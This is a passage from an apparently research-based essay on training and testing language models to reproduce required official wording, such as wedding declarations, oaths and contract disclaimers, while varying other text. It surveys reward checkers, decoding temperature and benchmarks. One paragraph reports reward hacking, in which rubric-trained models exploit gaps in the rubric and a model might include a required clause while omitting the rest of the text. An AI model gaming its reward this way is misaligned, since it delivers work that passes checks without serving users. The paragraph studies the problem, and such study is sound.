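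Some institutions have never written down what they want. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo describe an invented user's taste from 32 of that user's choices. With this description, their reward model agreed with the user 76% of the time, compared with 53% with no description and 80% with the true description. So a hospital might be able to supply a few dozen past choices between drafts instead of a style guide.

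### Checking for required elements

*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for an advertising slogan that starts with "X" and has no more than 15 words. A reward model for writing quality gave 8.9 to a slogan that followed these rules and 9.0 to one that broke them. The paper's method adds a second model, which lists the requirements in the request and checks whether a response meets all of them. Any response that fails loses enough points to fall below the average of its group, and training makes below-average responses less likely.

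The penalty $\delta$ has to satisfy

$$\delta \ge \frac{n\,(r_{\max} + \gamma) - \sum r_i}{n - k}$$

where $n$ responses have scores $r_i$, $k$ of them fail, $r_{\max}$ is the highest failing score and $\gamma$ is a safety margin. If three drafts score 7, 8 and 4, the one with 8 fails and the margin is 1, the penalty is (27 − 19)/2 = 4. The failing draft drops to 4, below the new average of 5. A fixed penalty of 1 would have left it at 7, still above an average of 6, and training would have encouraged it.

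The table gives results for one model, Qwen2.5-32B. The first column of figures shows how often its text beat the best of six other models' texts, as chosen by experts.

| Reward used in training | Wins against the expert-chosen text | Score for complex instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.9% | 74.8% |
| Writing quality only | 8.0% | 68.4% |
| Requirements only | 1.2% | 83.9% |
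| Average of the two | 6.4% | 73.9% |
| Adjusted penalty | 11.6% | 79.0% |

The all-or-nothing check suits a marriage declaration because a partial declaration doesn't marry the couple. But the checker takes its list of requirements from the request, and a request for a light-hearted ceremony doesn't mention Article 1:67. The method also discards any prompt for which every draft fails, because there is no good draft to learn from. If the model always omits the declaration, it won't learn to include it until somebody adds a correct draft, even if the checker's list covers Dutch law.

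Ordinary code can check simple requirements. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) extracted 8,887 of them from about 5,000 prompts, and 31% were requirements to include particular text. The paper reserves rubrics (lists of criteria for a judge) and overall scores for meaning and quality, which such code can misjudge. For example, code that looks for "merchantability" in a disclaimer would also accept "We are proud to offer a full warranty of merchantability".

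A checker can find requirements the user never mentioned if it has a reference answer. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), a language model extracts points of content and style from a reference answer, and fixed rules score each response against them. A registrar could write the reference. However, the method averages the content and style scores, so a draft that scores 0.6 for content and 1.0 for style beats one that scores 1.0 and 0.5. If leaving out a clause would void the document, that clause shouldn't be part of an average, because good style could make up for its absence.

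*Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses a gate to combine two signals. The first is a check that the answer is correct. The second comes from a component that learns to tell the model's writing from human examples and rewards writing that resembles them. In three domains, this method matched the style more closely and produced more variety than training on correctness alone, with similar gains in accuracy. The method needs a reliable correctness check and a moderate number of examples, and training can be unstable. Registrars' scripts might serve as the examples.

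Any list of requirements can be incomplete, and models trained on one tend to exploit what it leaves out. In a medical experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong language models compared the answers of a model trained with a rubric to those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Similarly, a model rewarded only for including the declaration could include it and omit the rest of the wedding ceremony.

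Training a model to pass checks doesn't have to make its output less varied. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), base models trained directly with rewards for following instructions kept 99% of their diversity on average, compared with 88% for those rewarded for writing working code. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because models trained this way gave much weaker answers than fully trained ones.

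Raters' lack of legal or medical knowledge is harder to fix. Telling them that a text is for the town hall won't help if they have never heard of Article 1:67, and adding a few experts to the pool won't help much. Suppose nine raters in ten are laypeople who choose the charming ceremony 70% of the time, and the tenth is a registrar who never does. The charming ceremony still wins 63% of comparisons, and a reward model fitted to those comparisons would score it about half a point higher. It would be better to have a registrar, or a checker that a registrar has tested, decide whether a text is valid, and let anyone judge separately whether it is funny.

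### Lowering the randomness around fixed wording

A language model's temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. At temperature $T$, software raises each word's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to total 100%. Small changes add up over a long formula. Suppose that at each of 30 words a model gives the correct word a 99% chance and one alternative 1%:

| Temperature | Chance that all 30 words are correct |
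|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.7% |
| 1.0 | 74% |
| 1.5 | 25% |

*Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* (Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) adds a small network to a Llama model to choose the temperature, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The model writes several responses at different temperatures, and a reward model or a check for correctness scores them. The small network learns to prefer the temperature that produced the best response over the one that produced the worst. It learned to choose low temperatures for mathematics and high ones for stories.

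It could also vary the temperature within a text. In one test, every sentence of a story had to begin with "Ab", and the scores reflected both the story's quality and whether it followed this rule. The average temperature was 0.21 at the start of a sentence and 0.55 elsewhere. A wedding text similarly needs a low temperature for the vow and a higher one for the jokes.

More recent work extends the idea. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) trains a model's choice of temperature together with its writing, for reasoning tasks. In *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates*, Kong and Lin (2026) infer the social setting from a model's internal activity as it reads the prompt. They assign a temperature to each of nine kinds of setting, from 0.3 for "rigorous" to 1.5 for "playful", and blend these temperatures into one for the response. On a test of open-ended instructions, the method had a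 win rate of 30.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best fixed temperature.

The system did badly on school mathematics, with 65.3% of answers correct, compared with 77.2% when the model always chose the most probable word. It classed only 5% of the problems as rigorous and a quarter as brainstorming. Kong and Lin explain that such problems give few clues about a social setting. A contract clause pasted in without comment may give just as few. A relaxed civil wedding is hard to classify for another reason: the ceremony is both formal and playful, but the system puts those at opposite ends of one scale.

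Temperature also can't supply missing content. If a model's most probable light-hearted ceremony has no declaration, the model will leave it out every time at a temperature of zero.

### Copying the official text

A developer could keep a library of official forms, train the model to identify the document and the jurisdiction, and have ordinary software insert the fixed wording so that the model doesn't have to compose it. The model would fill in the names and write the surrounding text. Training would reward choosing the right form and leaving its wording unchanged, and would score novelty only in the surrounding text. The Osage Nation's consumer disclaimer would then be as easy to reproduce as the American president's oath, even if it rarely appeared in the training data.

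This proposal relies on the library for accuracy, and libraries go out of date. If one still contained the breast-imaging term "lobular", the model would put a withdrawn word into every report that needed "lobulated". Worse, an automatic check built from the same library would penalize the correct word during training. Each entry needs a date, a jurisdiction and someone to keep it current. When the model can't confirm that a text is in force, it should tell the user where to check.

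Filters against verbatim copying could also stop a model from giving the expected text. A developer might block long matches with existing text so that a model doesn't reproduce copyrighted books or private records. The president's oath has 35 words, so a filter that stopped matches of 30 words would interrupt it near the end. If the model then reworded the oath to get past the filter, the result would look right to anyone who didn't compare it with the Constitution. A list of exempt texts would solve this for oaths and statutes, but private bodies own some standard contracts and translations of liturgy, and the developer would need their permission to include those.

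### Matching how much people vary

Another approach is to drop the novelty reward and train the model on human examples until its answers vary as much as people's do. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety by the chance that two answers to the same prompt match. Suppose 95% of registrars use the statutory question and the other 5% share one accepted variant. Two randomly chosen scripts then match about 90% of the time. If poets use 20 openings equally often, the openings of two poems match 5% of the time. A model that reproduced both rates would be conventional with declarations and varied with poems without anyone having to choose a λ.

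The paper divides the model's matching rate by the human one, so a ratio above 1 means the model is too repetitive and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. On opinion surveys, three of four small models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 training examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. On programming problems, where the paper compares program structure, the models started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1. However, training on a small dataset can make the ratio worse. One model that began close to the human level on a survey rose to 2.22 before it recovered.

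The paper also proves that the two matching rates differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones. At a divergence of 0.01, for example, the rates differ by at most 0.1.

But the right amount of variety doesn't guarantee that the wording is correct. A model that always writes the same void declaration has the same matching rate as one that always writes the same valid one. If some of the registrars' scripts lack a required promise, the model will learn to omit it about as often as they do, so somebody has to check the scripts before training.

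Training of this kind can also damage creative writing. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on answers from *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess what 100 people said in a survey. The model's answers became more like those of the people surveyed. But about a third of its short stories broke off, and its jokes regularly stopped before the punchline, including one that consisted entirely of "Why did the scarecrow win an award?"

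This evidence is thin because it comes from one very small model, two creative prompts and Jo's own reading of the results. The training answers were only a few words long, so the model may mainly have learned to stop early, rather than become less inventive. Its unfinished jokes were more varied than the original model's finished ones. Oaths and disclaimers are also short, so a developer who trains a model on them should mix in some full-length stories and check that it still finishes its jokes.

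## Measuring whether a model keeps to expected forms

The usual tests won't show a developer whether one of these training methods worked. Tests of novelty consist mainly of requests for which people want varied answers. Ordinary preference votes come from people who may not know, for example, that a wedding ceremony needs a declaration.

### Tests that expect variety

For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,100 prompts that they expected people to answer in many different ways. They wrote 100 themselves, such as "Tell me a riddle", and had GPT-4o pick the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. They told GPT-4o to exclude requests for a specific fact and requests to rewrite a text. The second exclusion removes many cases where a model could lose wording that users expect, such as when a landlord asks for a lease in a friendlier tone.

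The model answers each prompt ten times. A classifier groups answers that offer the user much the same thing, and the score is

$$\text{utility} = \frac{1-p}{1-p^{10}} \sum_{i=1}^{10} p^{\,i-1} u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ on a scale of 1 to 10, or 0 if the answer repeats an earlier one. The chance that the user asks for another answer is $p$, which the researchers set at 0.8. Suppose someone used this score for the registrar's question at a Dutch wedding. A model that gave the perfect statutory answer ten times would score 2.2 out of 10, while a model that gave ten different answers of middling quality would score 5.

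NoveltyBench wasn't meant for such prompts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure how much variety users want, and that consistency is crucial in health care and legal help. But a developer who relied on this score wouldn't learn from it that a model had begun to reword declarations. Ismayilzada and colleagues set their novelty record on the 100 handwritten prompts, so that result can't show how their training affected conventional texts.

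*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger collection, Infinity-Chat. GPT-4o sorted real user queries into 26,070 with many good answers and 8,817 with only one. The researchers used 100 of the first kind to study repetition. The second group may contain some requests for fixed wording, but no query was longer than 200 characters before editing, which is too short to include the text of a lease.

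For part of the collection, 25 people judged each example. That many opinions are useful for judging taste. When an example depends on a legal rule, though, judges who don't know the rule can outvote the one registrar who does.

Infinity-Chat also shows that the choice of comparison affects how uniform a model's answers seem. Jiang and colleagues found that a model's answers to the same prompt usually had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the random pairs mostly answer unrelated prompts, so they would differ more anyway. Some of the effect remained under a stricter comparison. Human wedding toasts also resemble one another, so a test for undue stiffness should likewise compare the model's toasts with toasts that people wrote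 for the same request.

### Tests of contract clauses

Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, come closer to testing operative wording. They asked four small models to write 22 types of contract clause. Each prompt targeted one of 34 ways a clause can fail, and the other party was a business, a consumer or a government.

Three language models scored the clauses on nine qualities, from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (likely to be void, illegal or the subject of a lawsuit). The worst of the nine scores became the clause's overall score, so a clause with eight 1s and a single 4 would get a 4 overall, even though its average of 1.3 looks excellent.

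| Model | Ready to use (1) | Seriously defective (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 13.3% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 9.3% | 27.9% |

Of the 8,869 clauses, only seven scored a 5, but another 23% scored a 4. Consumer contracts had the most serious defects. The models were good at formal drafting and at writing coherent clauses, but worse at complying with regulations and allocating risk. One clause provided that disputes "shall be resolved appropriately between the parties", without naming the governing law or where the parties would settle them.

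The worst-score rule suits law, where one defect can ruin a clause, but it magnifies the judges' mistakes. If a judge wrongly gave a 4 on 2% of the individual qualities, about 17% of good clauses would look seriously defective. People reviewed only about a tenth of the output, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was both a judge and one of the models under test, though it came last, so it can't have favoured itself much. Narayanan and Singh didn't tie the test to one jurisdiction, although the words a disclaimer needs differ between New York and the Osage Nation. Since every prompt asked for a contract clause, the test can't show whether a model uses contract language when someone wants another kind of writing, such as a poem.

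In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice flaws in contracts. They used AI to plant flaws in real contracts, producing more than 7,500 altered versions. There were five kinds of flaw: ambiguity, omission, inconsistent terms, broken structure and contradiction. Each kind could conflict with either the law or another part of the document, making ten types in total.

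Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged more than 90% of the altered contracts from one of the two source collections. But it also flagged nearly all the sound ones, so it was right only about half the time overall, no better than if it had flagged every contract. When asked which law a flaw violated, even the best model was right less than 14% of the time.

These models are old, and today's would probably do much better. The flaws are also somewhat uncertain. Three language-technology specialists checked a quarter of them and accepted 98.6%, but the one legal expert confirmed only that the categories were realistic. Like ACORD, which tests how well software finds clauses, this test doesn't measure what a model writes. But planting known defects and seeing whether the checker finds them seems a good way to test an automatic checker.

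### Tests of style and instructions

Linguists can compare a model's text with human text from the same register. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) counted 67 linguistic features, such as past-tense verbs, in conversations, academic introductions, how-to articles, stories and news reports. They calculated the distance between human and model texts in each register by adding the average similarity among the human texts to the average similarity among the model's texts, then subtracting twice the average similarity between the two sets. If those averages were 0.60, 0.64 and 0.60, the distance would be 0.04. The distance between two sets of human texts rarely exceeds about 0.0025.

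All seven open models were outside the human range in every register. In every register except conversation, their texts also tended to vary less than people's. This comparison provides the human baseline needed to test for stiffness, but it isn't suited to checking operative wording. The method needs texts of about 300 words or more, which rules out oaths and most disclaimers. Feature counts also miss small but important changes. "I" and "we" are both first-person pronouns, so a valid baptism, which uses "I", would get the same count as an invalid one that uses "we".

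Patreucha (2026), in *Formal Adequacy Index (based on Polish-language material)*, compares how formal a text is with how formal the situation requires it to be. If $F$ is the observed formality and $E$ the expected formality, the text is adequate when

$$-\delta^- \le F - E \le \delta^+$$

The tolerances for being too formal and too casual can differ. Where readers expect high formality, Patreucha lets a text be 2 points too formal but only 1 point too casual. Where they expect low formality, it reverses these limits. Too much variation and too much stiffness should also have separate limits, since the harm they do depends on the occasion.

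In a trial on 420 Polish emails apologizing for lateness, only 108 were rated adequate. The low count is probably due more to the index than to the emails, because Patreucha estimated $E$ from facts about the recipient and $F$ from readability, politeness markers and length, without first checking that the two scales matched. A formality score also can't detect a missing declaration.

OpenAI's test of whether models follow its Model Spec covers a wider range of behaviour. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that test 225 points in the Spec. Each prompt has a short note on what a good answer must do, and GPT-5 Thinking grades the answers. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

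One of their examples does concern a fixed form. A developer has told a chatbot to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. The correct answer is one haiku. This tests whether a model keeps to a stated form, whereas the guests in Zwolle needed someone to supply wording they hadn't been given. The suite has fewer than three prompts for each point, which is too few to measure precisely how often a model keeps to a stated form.

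### Matched prompts

A better test would use pairs of prompts that make the same request and differ only in whether the form matters:

| Request | The form matters | Fresh wording is welcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write a funny wedding ceremony | The registrar will read it at the town hall in Zwolle to marry the couple | The registrar who married the couple on Tuesday will read it at their party |
| Make this disclaimer friendlier | It goes on the sales contract for a used mower | An actor playing a shady mower dealer will read it in a sketch |
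| Polish this paragraph about the vessel | It comes from the contract for the sale of a yacht | It comes from a magazine article about the sale |

Both wedding prompts mention a registrar, so a model can't pass by adding a declaration whenever it sees that word. Other pairs should avoid legal vocabulary. The developer must also keep the test pairs out of the training data, because a model trained on them may have learned only those cases.

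A third prompt that simply asks for the standard text would show whether the model knows the form at all.

### Checking the answers

Ordinary software can first search for the exact official wording, which settles most of the easy cases. Somebody still has to check that a nearby joke doesn't undercut it. Answers without the official wording should go to someone who knows what the authority accepts, such as a registrar for a Dutch declaration. Ordinary readers' judgements of whether two answers differ aren't enough here, although Jain and colleagues used them to test their diversity measure.

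The expert shouldn't know which model wrote the text, and should be able to answer "accept", "reject" or "I would have to check". The third answer matters because wording that a registrar has to check against the law is a nuisance even if it is valid. A second expert should judge some of the same texts to show how often the two experts disagree.

If a language model does part of the checking, the developer can test that model on 50 valid declarations and 50 copies with the legal duties deleted. The set should include both human and model text, since Boggia's detector for rhetorical corrections was far more reliable on model text.

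In the other half of the test, readers judge whether the answer is a stock text or contains unnecessary legal wording. They should see human and model answers mixed, without labels. A toast that ends with "the bride and groom" shouldn't count as stiff if most human toasts end that way.

Each prompt also needs to be run several times. Zhang and colleagues found that over 90% of 67 papers introducing benchmarks judged models on a single answer or the best one. A model that leaves out the declaration one time in ten would usually pass such a test. According to the instructions for running OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals*, the published results average 20 answers to each prompt. Averaging catches occasional failures, but an average of 90% doesn't show whether the model fails every time on a tenth of the prompts, perhaps because it lacks knowledge of Osage law, or fails one time in ten on every prompt.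 In the second case, the chance of ten good answers in a row is only 35%.

Evaluators should report the share of prompts for which the operative wording was valid in every response. They should measure the variety of the surrounding text separately. If ten wedding ceremonies all contain the same declaration and the same joke about in-laws, the declaration is fine, but the joke should have varied.

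### Reporting both mistakes

Suppose two models each answer 200 pairs once. The first makes 60 errors of undue variation (30%) and 10 of undue stiffness (5%). The second makes 8 errors of undue variation (4%) and 80 of undue stiffness (40%). A third model that always gives a stock form would score 0% and 100%, so it would rank first in any test that reported only undue variation.

Adding the errors together doesn't solve this. The first model makes 70 and the second 88, which makes the first look better. But if undue variation is 20 times as bad as undue stiffness, the second model does much less harm in the test. Even that depends on the test having equal numbers of both kinds of prompt. The last column shows the cost if only 60 of every 1,000 real requests need the expected form:

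| Model | Undue variation | Undue stiffness | Cost in the test | Cost per 1,000 real requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 5% | 1,210 | 407 |
| Second | 4% | 40% | 240 | 424 |
| Always recites | 0% | 100% | 200 | 940 |

The model that always recites has the lowest total error in the test and by far the highest in ordinary use, while the first two end up nearly equal. A hospital and a greeting-card company receive very different mixes of requests. If the report gives both error rates, each can calculate the total error for its own mix.

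The share of pairs in which a model gets both answers right is also useful. It must be between 65% and 70% for the first model and between 56% and 60% for the second, and it is 0% for the model that always recites. It is hard to inflate, but it doesn't show which mistake a model tends to make, so it should accompany the two rates.

The 4% is also less exact than it looks, because it rests on only eight errors. A standard formula for a 95% interval, known as the Wilson interval, is

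$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.04$, $n = 200$ and $z = 1.96$, the result is 0.049 ± 0.028, or about 2% to 8%. The first model's 30% has an interval of about 24% to 37%, so the test separates the two. It couldn't separate a model at 4% from one at 6%. With 2,000 pairs, the interval around 4% would shrink to about 3% to 5%. A model that fails 1.5% of the time would still get a perfect score on 200 prompts about once in 20 attempts.

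Adding new prompts narrows the interval much more than repeating the same ones. Ten answers to each of 20 prompts also make 200, but answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 200 answers give about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval around 4% runs from about 1% to 16%.

### When people disagree about the form

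For some texts, an authority decides which form is correct. A test about Catholic baptism should follow the Vatican's ruling against "we", even if every parishioner on the panel prefers that word. Customary texts often have no such authority, and two communities may expect different forms. The prompt should then name the community, and its members should judge the answer. Patreucha warns that an index built on one community's norms can mark other people's ways of writing as inadequate.

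Members of a single community may disagree too, as when a congregation is divided over a revised blessing. In a study of people's values, OpenAI had participants rate criteria for a response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), so each rating records both which side a person takes and how much they care. The same scale would work for the blessing if the results included more than the average. An average of zero could come from 20 members who don't mind either way, or from ten who rate the new words 10 and ten who rate them −10.

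The participants could also write their own criteria, but nobody else saw or rated them. That would be a serious gap for a blessing, because the one member who remembers that a line quotes the founder's prayer might add this as a criterion, and the others would never be asked about it. A second round in which everyone rates the added criteria would fix this.

Choosing the panel partly decides who has authority. Clergy and engaged couples may well disagree on whether the bride should promise to obey. Bloch would expect the people in charge of a ritual to defend its wording, so a test that consulted only them would measure the model's obedience to them. It's better to publish each group's verdicts separately.

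If a group remains split, the test shouldn't count either version as an error. It can instead check whether the model asks which text the congregation uses, or at least tells the user there are two.
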